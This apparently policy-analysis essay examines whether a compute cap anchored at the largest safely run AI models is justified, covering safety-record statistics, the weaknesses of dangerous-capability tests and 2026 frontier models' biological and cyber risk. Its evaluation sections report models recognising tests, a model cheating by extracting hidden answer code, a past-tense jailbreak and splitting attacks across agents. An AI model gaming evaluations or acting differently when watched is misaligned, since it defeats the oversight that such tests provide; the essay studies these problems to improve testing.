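More models pass any fixed level of training compute each year, but few come close to the largest run. According to Epoch AI, the historical median is three notable models a year with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. Even if fifteen such models caused no catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per model would still be 18%. Many of those models would also have used several times less compute than the largest.

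A treaty would gradually improve the evidence. Developers now keep moving on to larger runs, but under a fixed cap they would go on training models close to the cap, and runs without a catastrophe would accumulate at that scale. However, this evidence would arrive only after the treaty had permitted the runs.

### Shared methods and data

The formula assumes that models are independent, but large language models have much in common. Nearly all use a version of the same network design, the transformer. They learn from much of the same web text, and developers copy one another's published methods. Epoch AI even counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model, because R1 is V3 with different post-training. If 30 models provided only as much evidence as five independent ones, the bound would rise from 9.5% to 45%.

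Having separate companies build the models does not solve this. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different occasions. This helped much less than it would have if the failures had been independent, because the teams made similar mistakes and some inputs were hard for every version. Similarly, 30 AI models may all have clean records for the same reason, such as nobody having yet put any of them in the situation that would bring out the danger.

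Similarity between models also supports the case for a cap in one respect. If the next model is nearly a copy of the last, the last one's record is better evidence about it than the formula implies. The record is much weaker evidence about a model built in a new way.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, showed how doubts about whether tests are independent affect confidence in a system's reliability. In one example, an assessor is 75% sure before testing that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to be confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the tests are independent, confidence approaches certainty as failure-free results accumulate. If the assessor allows for a chance that the results are linked, the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs rises for a while and then falls, because a very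 long run without failures may mean that the tests were too easy or that the checkers missed failures.

The result is less gloomy if the system might be incapable of failing at all. Let θ be the assessor's initial probability of that, and φ the initial probability that results are positively linked. With enough clean tests, the lowest justified confidence then settles at about:

θ / (θ + φ)

With θ at 70% and φ at 10%, it settles at 87.5%, however long the testing continues. This case resembles the AI record more closely, since present models may simply lack catastrophic capabilities. Alternatively, they may have such capabilities that circumstances have not yet revealed. Both explanations predict a clean record, so distinguishing between them requires testing the models directly, not more years without a catastrophe.

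### Short exposure under safeguards

What a safety record can prove depends on how long the models have been in use, as well as how many there are. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon with a model's help would still have to do the laboratory work, and the developer might replace the model before that work was finished. If the developer has published the model, copies stay in circulation long after it is replaced, so one harmless year is weak evidence about what people will do with it in its fifth year.

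Most of this exposure has also taken place under safeguards, so the record is mostly evidence about models that have them, but a training cap would also permit models that don't. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to calculate reliability in one environment from results in another.

Later researchers have made some progress on this for self-driving cars. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a vehicle has completed 200 driving scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from its old setting raises confidence in its safety from 84% to only about 90%. More old evidence adds almost nothing beyond that, because the assessor's prior beliefs limit how far it can raise confidence. The new setting was also easier, with 9% of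 its scenarios adverse, against 14% in the old one. Going from guarded to unguarded AI is a move to a harder setting, so the old evidence should carry over less well.

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because of the same mistake. Its engineers reused navigation software that had worked on the smaller Ariane 4. The new rocket's faster sideways motion produced a number too large for the software to handle, and the rocket was lost less than a minute after launch.

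### Models, conversations or years

Counting conversations instead of models makes n much larger but adds no evidence. Suppose an AI service has handled a billion conversations without a catastrophe. The upper bound is then three in a billion per conversation. If the service handles another billion conversations next year, the expected number of catastrophes at that rate is three. After a clean record, the upper bound on the expected number of catastrophes over the same amount of future activity is always about three, however small the unit.

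Measuring the record in calendar time gives a similarly weak result. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If no AI catastrophe occurred between then and December 2026, the record covers about 3.7 years, and the upper bound is 3/3.7, or about 0.8 catastrophes a year. Calendar time also doesn't account for growth in use. If use doubles every year, people will use AI as much in the coming year as in all previous years combined.

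A training cap determines which runs developers may carry out, so each run should count as one trial. A company deciding whether to keep a model online should count conversations instead. A billion conversations with one model make that model's run a more informative trial, but they are still evidence about only one model.

### What safety engineers concluded

Engineers faced these limits when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. Rules for civil aircraft called for less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

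They then asked how much failure-free operation it would take to establish such a rate. For an observer with no prior opinion, after t₀ hours without failure, the probability of a further t hours without failure is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of doubling the record is therefore always one half. An observer would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years for a single aircraft, to have an even chance of seeing a billion more. Applied to the 3.7 years since GPT-4, the formula gives only a 27% chance of another ten years without a catastrophe. This is a poor forecast because people know more about AI than the formula assumes, but it shows how little confidence can come from the record alone.

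Strong prior beliefs can make up for a short record, but they need their own justification. Littlewood and Strigini found that to claim a median of a million hours before failure after only a thousand hours of testing, an observer essentially had to believe in the million hours from the start. A developer's past successes do not add much either. If a method has produced n sound products in n attempts, Laplace's rule gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will be sound. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, because no one had a good measure of how similar two software projects were.

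A failure-free record can also miss rare faults. In data from some large computer systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Repairs can introduce new faults, so engineers need a fresh period of failure-free operation after each change. AI developers change their models often, and each update makes the earlier record weaker evidence about the current model.

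Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini judged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but doubts about whether the tests would detect every failure had become more important. They said they had not set a universal numerical limit on what engineers could prove, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They wrote that when no one can demonstrate that a system meets a requirement, society can use it with limited confidence, decline to use it, or openly accept a lower standard as a political decision about risk. Governments that adopted an anchored cap would be in much the same position.

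The more recent *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) examines how far a clean record can support a claim about a limited future. It starts with the difficulty of proving a long-run death rate for self-driving cars. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. By the classical method, a carmaker would need 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its car is at least as safe. Someone already 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than American drivers would need only 69 million.

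They therefore ask the more modest question of how much longer the system can run, given its operation so far, before the risk of an accident becomes unacceptable. They assume that an observer starts with some probability that the system has no dangerous fault, and they take the most pessimistic view of everything else. An observer who starts out 82% sure that there is no such fault can be 95% confident that no accident will happen over a future period as long as the past one, while one who starts out 50% sure can be that confident only for a period one fifth as long. To be 99% confident over an equal period, the observer has to start out 96% sure.

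This suits a treaty better than a demand for proof of permanent safety, because governments could review the cap after a few years. The comparison is limited because most of the confidence still comes from the initial belief. The method also assumes that the same system keeps running in the same conditions, while an anchored cap lets developers keep training new models.

### When a catastrophe would leave no observers

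Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so anyone who examines the historical record will find no extinction in it. In a 2010 paper, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called the histories that no one could observe the "anthropic shadow". They wrote that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly extinguish humanity. If they are right, our survival through years of AI use is no evidence that AI will not kill everyone.

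Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is itself evidence about risk. Suppose that AI carries either a 50% or a 1% chance of extinction each year. Humanity would have about a 6% chance of surviving four years in the first case and a 96% chance in the second, so being alive after four years favours the lower risk by about 15 to one. Thomas therefore considers a familiar fishing analogy misleading. In that analogy, survivors are like someone whose net has six-inch holes, who catches only longer fish and so learns nothing about how many small fish are in the pond.

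Thomas accepts part of the original argument. In a model where each volcanic eruption has some chance of ending life, survivors should expect the true eruption rate to be higher than the rate in their past record. But long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out, so with enough data the observed rate is a reliable guide to the true one.

This seems right, so observer selection is not a good reason to ignore the record. But the record is still short, and a few years without extinction are weak evidence against a risk of, say, 1% a year.

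The problem hardly arises for smaller catastrophes. An attack that killed a million people would leave billions to report it, so the absence of such attacks is ordinary evidence. It is also indirect evidence about extinction through misuse, since attacks that fall far short of killing everyone would probably come first. This inference is weaker for a model that acts against people on its own initiative. If it waited until it was likely to succeed, there might be no smaller disasters beforehand.

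### Whether smaller means safer

Counting every run above a level as evidence for that level assumes that smaller models are safer. Similar assumptions often hold for physical structures. For example, a bridge that can carry a loaded lorry can carry a car. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software usually lacks such continuity. It fails when particular events combine, and there is often no single measure of stress that engineers can keep low.

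Specialised biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, are the clearest counterexample for AI. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in 2025. The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, that took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly 2% of 10^26. The first Evo model took around 10^22 FLOP. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory.

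The experiment shows that a model can design working viruses after training on a small fraction of the compute used for the largest chatbots. It does not show that a small model can cause a catastrophe, because these viruses do not infect people and Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. But a cap at 10^26 FLOP would permit someone to train a model like Evo on dangerous human viruses, and the clean record of the largest chatbots is no evidence about the safety of such a model.

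In 2023, a US executive order required reports on general models above 10^26 FLOP, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. An international treaty could likewise give each kind of model its own cap. Each kind would then need its own record of safe runs, and the records for specialised models are even shorter than the record for general ones. Even among general language models, a large run is good evidence about a smaller one only if the two use similar methods and data.

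### The defender's reply

A defender of the anchored cap can accept all of this and point out that negotiators still have to choose a number. The evidence at C may be weak, but there is no direct evidence above it. Laplace's rule gives the next trial a 50% chance of going wrong when there have been no trials, 33% after one harmless trial and 3.1% after 30. Nobody should take the 50% literally, but the order is right. A run that resembles earlier harmless runs is more likely to be safe than one larger than anything tried before.

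The same reasoning also favours setting the cap below C. In April 2025, about 30 clean runs supported a cap at 10^25 FLOP, while a single run supported a cap at C. Someone who wants to base the cap on the evidence should therefore lean towards a level that many runs have reached.

Toxicologists start from a similar figure, the "no observed adverse effect level", which is the highest dose at which a study found no harm. Regulators commonly divide this level by 100 when they use an animal study to set a limit for people.

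Lowering the cap prevents developers from training some useful models. The strength of the safety evidence depends on how thoroughly models were tested as well as on the number of clean runs, so one large model that testers have examined thoroughly may be better evidence than 30 that nobody has examined closely. The case for setting the cap at C, instead of well below it, depends on how much those tests can detect.

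## How good the tests behind "observed safe" are

A test for dangerous capabilities gives only indirect evidence of safety. Testers see a model fail at certain tasks and infer that it could not help cause a catastrophe. The inference is sound if a dangerous model would have succeeded at those tasks.

### From threat model to verdict

Testers begin with a threat model, an account of how a catastrophe could happen and what normally prevents it. For a biological attack, it might describe someone without laboratory training who can obtain a virus but doesn't know how to grow it. The testers then write tasks that stand in for the difficult step, such as working out why a cell culture has died. They score the AI model on these tasks, often alongside human experts, and compare the result with a threshold chosen beforehand to mark the least capability that would seriously help an attacker. If the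 model scores well below the threshold, the testers conclude that it lacks the capability.

The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with its November models, follows this pattern. It covers threat modelling for biological and chemical weapons, and has one set of biological tests for a "High" capability level and another for a more severe "Critical" level. Cyberattack and AI self-improvement have their own tests, and other sections describe safeguards.

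A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it can do it. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have chosen the wrong task, given the model poor tools or stopped too soon.

### What a pass is worth

Sensitivity is the probability that a test detects a dangerous capability when the model has it. If 20 of 100 models had the capability, a test with 60% sensitivity and no false alarms would catch 12 of them and miss 8. The 80 harmless models would also pass, so a model that passed would still have an 8 in 88 chance, or about 9%, of being dangerous.

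Bayes' rule gives the general result. If π is the probability of danger before the test and s is the sensitivity, then:

probability of danger after a pass = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)]

| Sensitivity | Danger after a pass, if 20% before | Danger after a pass, if 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 41% |
| 60% | 9% | 29% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 1% |

Passing the weakest of these tests barely changes the estimated risk. Lowering a 20% risk to 1% takes a test with 96% sensitivity, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 99.6%. The starting probability matters just as much. It should be higher for the largest model ever trained than for a model like many before it, so the same pass gives less assurance about the largest models, where an anchored cap relies on it most.

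False alarms make a pass slightly less informative. If the test also wrongly flags a fifth of harmless models, the 2.4% risk that a passing model is dangerous rises to 3%. Running more tests can help a lot if they miss different things. Two tests that each have 60% sensitivity and miss models independently will together detect 84% of dangerous models, and a model that passes both has a 3.8% risk of being dangerous. If both tests rely on the same mistaken threat model, that risk stays at 9% after the second pass.

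Nobody knows the sensitivity of any real test for catastrophic capabilities. Doctors measure a test's sensitivity on patients known to have the disease, but no one has a set of models known to have a catastrophic capability. Researchers can therefore judge sensitivity only by looking for ways the tests go wrong.

### Threats nobody tested

Tests can detect only the threats they cover, so overall sensitivity is the chance that the tests cover a threat multiplied by the chance that they detect a threat they cover. If tests cover 80% of the ways a model could be dangerous and detect 75% of what they cover, sensitivity is 60%. If the risk is 20% before testing, passing even flawless tests with 80% coverage would leave a risk of almost 5%.

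*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries, concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail. It cites a finding that people could get round a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In red-teaming, testers attack a model as an adversary would and can adapt to what they see, so they find some problems that fixed tests miss. But the results vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and what tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk may still be high when a red team finds none.

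Companies also partly decide which threats to test for. OpenAI's card groups its capability tests under biology and chemistry, cyberattack and self-improvement. California's SB 53 also names radiological and nuclear weapons. If a treaty accepted each developer's own list, a verdict of "safe" would cover different dangers for different developers.

### Tasks unlike real use

Many tests measure something other than the ability they are supposed to measure. Bengio and colleagues give the example of multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer using shortcuts. This inflates scores, so on a test for dangerous knowledge it would tend to cause false alarms. Tests can also miss problems. In one study Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice,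 even though their benchmark scores barely changed.

A model's score also depends on the software that passes it tasks and carries out its actions. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the operator's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system. If a dangerous-capability test had a threshold of 80%, a model with those two scores would be judged safe with the standard software and unsafe with the adapter.

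The most closely studied capability measure is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take people about two to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for the models. Progress from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

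ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, then examined the human times. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats that average as exact. When ErnestScribbler varied these assumptions, the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. If the people METR timed were faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so if the measured horizon is 40 hours, the true one could be anywhere from 17 to 92.

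A single model's capability level is less certain than the trend across models, which matters more for a cap than for a forecast. A forecast of how fast AI is improving can rely on the trend, but judging a model "safe" means comparing its level with a fixed threshold.

### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when most leading models score near the maximum, so that it no longer distinguishes them. Time horizons had been doubling about every four months, which is eightfold in a year, so a test whose hardest task was eight times longer than the best model could handle might be nearly useless a year later.

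In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In November, METR published an update with new tasks that would take people far longer, and some that were more open-ended. But in their report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

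One reason is that a computer can check whether a program works, but judging a research plan takes an expert's time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that scores on easily checked tasks overstate what models can do in open-ended research. That is reassuring about automated AI research, but less so about cyberattacks, because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded as easily as it can check ordinary programming.

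If a model scores very high on a virology test, testers cannot conclude that it is safe, so saturation alone does not make a dangerous model look safe. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in this position in 2025 with additional safeguards, but those safeguards are not evidence for setting a cap at the size of those models.

### Limited access for outside testers

A developer can test its own model for months, while outsiders usually depend on what the developer lets them see and for how long. Suppose a team would take six weeks on average to find a particular dangerous ability, and has the same chance of finding it in each week it is still looking. The chance of finding it within t weeks is then 1 − e^(−t/6). Two weeks of access would give a sensitivity of 28%, and twelve weeks would give 86%. Real searches are less regular, but Bengio and colleagues also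 note that faults often escape red teams with limited access or resources.

In its June summary of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports that before the model's release it received the finished model, another version called "railfree", the model's raw reasoning, and the company's answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary.

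Anthropic went further in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six testers office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material.

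An arrangement like this may satisfy readers who trust METR, but it would be a weak basis for a treaty. A government asked to accept a cap would have to take the decisive evidence on trust from a company in a rival country.

### Tests of one model at a time

Most capability tests give one copy of a model one task, but users can run many copies together, with some planning, some doing the work and some checking it. One reason MIRI doubts current safety verdicts, and proposes a cap below the frontier, is that evaluations don't cover broader interactions with AIs.

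A team of agents could be more dangerous than its members in several ways. A checker can catch errors that would ruin a single agent's attempt. Someone can also divide an attack into parts that each look harmless, so that no single copy has a reason to refuse. And agents may begin to cooperate without anyone arranging it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on unintended communication between agents, including engagement with messages from agents outside the company. Such tests examine what agents tend to do when they meet. Neither they nor tests of single copies show whether a thousand copies could together carry out an attack that one copy could not, and finding out would be expensive.

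### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell it is being tested, it may behave differently than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell. Two of the paper's writers work at the British government's AI Security Institute. The team collected 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, chosen from a pool of 20 to get that model's best performance.

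The result is a score known as AUROC. If one picks a test record and a real record at random, it is the probability that the model rates the test record as more test-like, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three company families the newest model did best:

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
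|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they regard the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answered honestly. The choice of questions could change a score by up to 0.08, more than the gap between some models. The real-use records came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

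*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals, to separate test prompts from real ones. The probes did this in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. A model can therefore register the difference without mentioning it. Some models do mention it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognized tests of its conduct and often understood their exact purpose. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to this awareness changed the model's safety-relevant behavior, which is good evidence that recognition affects results.

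If a model recognises that it is being tested, that does more harm to a test of conduct than to a test of ability. In a test of conduct, the model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it concludes that nothing is at stake. Noticing a test does not make a model less able, although the model might in principle underperform on purpose.

A model can also inflate its score by cheating. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Counting them as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Finding and exploiting a flaw in the test is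 also some evidence that a model is skilled at cyberattacks.

Developers have tried to make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real conversations. In one method, they delete the original model's last reply and have the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they regenerated the last nine messages.

### Once or every time

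A model may do a task very well on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how far apart a model's best and most dependable performance can be. They wrote 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They grouped the prompts into families of four close variants and gave them repeatedly to 18 models.

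The five best models answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in four was enough. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between the last two measures was 80 percentage points. The researchers chose starting questions that at least one leading model had got wrong, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary easy questions.

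For dangerous abilities, whether a model can do something even once usually matters more than how reliably it can do it. An attacker can try again, and can often tell whether a cyberattack has worked. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). A test that counts a 5% success rate as a failure would therefore badly understate the danger. METR's horizon has a similar limitation because it is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and a patient attacker could get some successes on much longer tasks.

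A model's reliability matters more when an attacker cannot easily retry or tell good results from bad. If a novice follows 100 steps of laboratory advice, each with a 97% chance of being right, and would not notice a mistake, the chance that every step is right is about 5%. A model trying to evade human control for months might face similar odds if one slip would expose it.

Unlike tests of ability, tests of conduct should focus on a model's worst runs. A model that respects its restrictions in 98% of runs will break them in 20,000 runs out of a million, so a good average or a single good run is weak evidence that the model is safe.

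### Weak tests raise the cap

An anchored cap gives anyone who wants a higher limit a reason to prefer tests that find little. If a company's largest model has a catastrophic capability, the model has a 10% chance of passing a test with 90% sensitivity and raising the cap, but a 70% chance if the sensitivity is 30%. The company can lower the sensitivity without falsifying anything, by choosing an easier set of tasks, allowing less time or leaving a threat off the list.

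The rule for combining results could make this better or worse. If three testers each have a sensitivity of 60% and unrelated blind spots, a dangerous model has a 78% chance of being cleared when the developer needs a pass from only one of them, and a 6.4% chance when it needs a pass from all three.

Ordinary safety testing creates a similar temptation, but a false pass there mainly affects the release of one model, not the limit for everyone. A shared limit also gives governments whose companies are behind a reason to show that a rival's largest model is dangerous. A treaty could use this incentive by letting states test one another's models before those models count towards the cap.

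### Standards, independent testers and the burden of proof

Minimum testing standards are the most direct remedy. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy website, reports an emerging consensus, even among countries that regulate AI very differently, that governments must promptly close the gap between test results and real performance. For an anchored cap, a standard would have to specify at least which threats to test, how long testers must have, and how they should treat cheating and repeated attempts. Li and colleagues also propose requiring developers to report, alongside each test score, how easily a model can recognise the test.

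A standard could also require evidence of how reliably the tests detect dangerous skills. One team could train one of several models to have a harmless stand-in for such a skill, and a second team could run the usual tests without knowing which model had it. How often the second team failed to find the skill would roughly measure what the tests miss. Planted skills may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, so good results could still somewhat overstate how well the tests work. Fixing the tests in a standard is also risky, because developers may train models to do well on them and the tests will saturate.

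Independent testers would reduce the conflict of interest if they had enough access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. In EconoTimes' account of Anthropic's arrangement with METR, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that testers' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A treaty body would need all three, and the power to show its evidence to the governments bound by the cap.

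The remaining proposal is to extend the developer's burden of proof to the tests, so that a developer would have to show that its tests would probably have detected the danger. This would remove most of the incentive for weak testing, because a test of unknown sensitivity would no longer raise the cap. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is currently no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. Under a strict rule, harmless models would fail too. If governments demanded proof of 96% sensitivity today, probably no model near the frontier would qualify.

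### Why the tests are still worth using

Defenders of evaluations can fairly reply that imperfect evidence is much better than none. Even when a test has only 60% sensitivity, a pass more than halves a 20% risk that the model is dangerous. Several known faults also make models look more capable than they are, including shortcuts on multiple-choice questions, undetected cheating and heavy use of tasks that a computer can mark. If a model still does badly, the evidence that it is safe is stronger.

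Testers can also check their own results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, in which an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating that would otherwise have distorted the scores. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR added that the approach would need considerable work as models rapidly became more capable.

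Evaluations can clear models well below the danger level with some confidence, but they are much less reliable for the most capable models, which are often also the largest. An early chatbot that could not follow a ten-step laboratory procedure, however testers phrased the request, was not going to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Testers could misjudge such a model's ability by a factor of two or three and still reach the right verdict. For a model that does nearly as well as experts, the same error could reverse the verdict. Such a model would also pass the easier tasks, so testers could not use failure on one of them to rule out danger.

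## Whether the largest models of 2026 still count as safe

The largest models of 2026 are the hardest to judge safe, and the level of a cap set at the largest safe runs depends on whether they qualify. Their developers disclose little about training compute. They disclose more about capabilities, and much of what they report is worrying.

### How large the largest runs were

The largest known run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the 4.6 × 10^26 it estimates for Grok-3. It also estimates that training took about 246 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours, equivalent to running 100,000 chips for a little over 100 days, and cost about $490 million. These figures are based largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

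The total for Grok 4 is uncertain. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at full speed, so 246 million chip-hours could yield at most roughly 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach 5 × 10^26, the chips would have had to average about 56% of full speed. Meta averaged about 40% when training Llama 3. At that rate, training Grok 4 took about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, unless xAI used a less precise number format that lets the chips run faster.

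There is less evidence for many other models. When a developer publishes neither the model's size nor the hardware it used, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models, so its table has no number for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that may have passed 10^25 FLOP.

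Estimates for the leading models of 2026 are mostly guesses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP, but that may not include the largest, which are sold under the names Mythos and Fable. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), used a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had earlier speculated that the first Mythos model took about 10^27 FLOP. He based this on Anthropic's total compute supply, which is weak evidence about any single run.

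Unreleased models could be larger still. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how much training the largest site could do in a month. At 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, twenty such runs come to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Lee expected another site, xAI's Colossus 2, to more than double that monthly total by the end of 2026, so a three-month run there could reach about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times the estimate for Grok 4. Nobody outside the companies knows whether anyone has tried a run that large. Nesov guesses that the run Anthropic has delayed until January will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

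An anchored cap would also give companies that want a high limit a reason to overstate the size of an old run. Outsiders could not catch this, because their estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more. Inspectors would need the original training logs and records of chip use.

The largest run does not necessarily produce the most capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered its very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. A large model that disappoints may be easy to clear as safe, and its training compute would then set a generous cap for better-designed successors.

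### Biological and chemical weapons

Until 2025, the leading companies generally said that their models did not give novices serious help with such weapons. In May 2025, however, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help people with only basic technical training, so it released the model under stricter protections. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help.

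The doubt now concerns more severe levels of risk. In June 2026 OpenAI tightened its controls as its models neared the top biology level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic did much the same.

Anthropic now sells one underlying model in two forms, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity have to apply for Mythos.

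None of this proves that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. The companies acted because they were unsure whether one could, and a cautious company will report such doubt long before the danger is real. But eighteen months of further testing have not removed the doubt.

### Cyberattack

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". The company paused some work on Astra and restricted the model's access to networks and tools.

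OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra four weeks later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. The company strengthened its protections and limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, but otherwise released the model to all paying ChatGPT users. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in an operating system's core and built working exploits for them.

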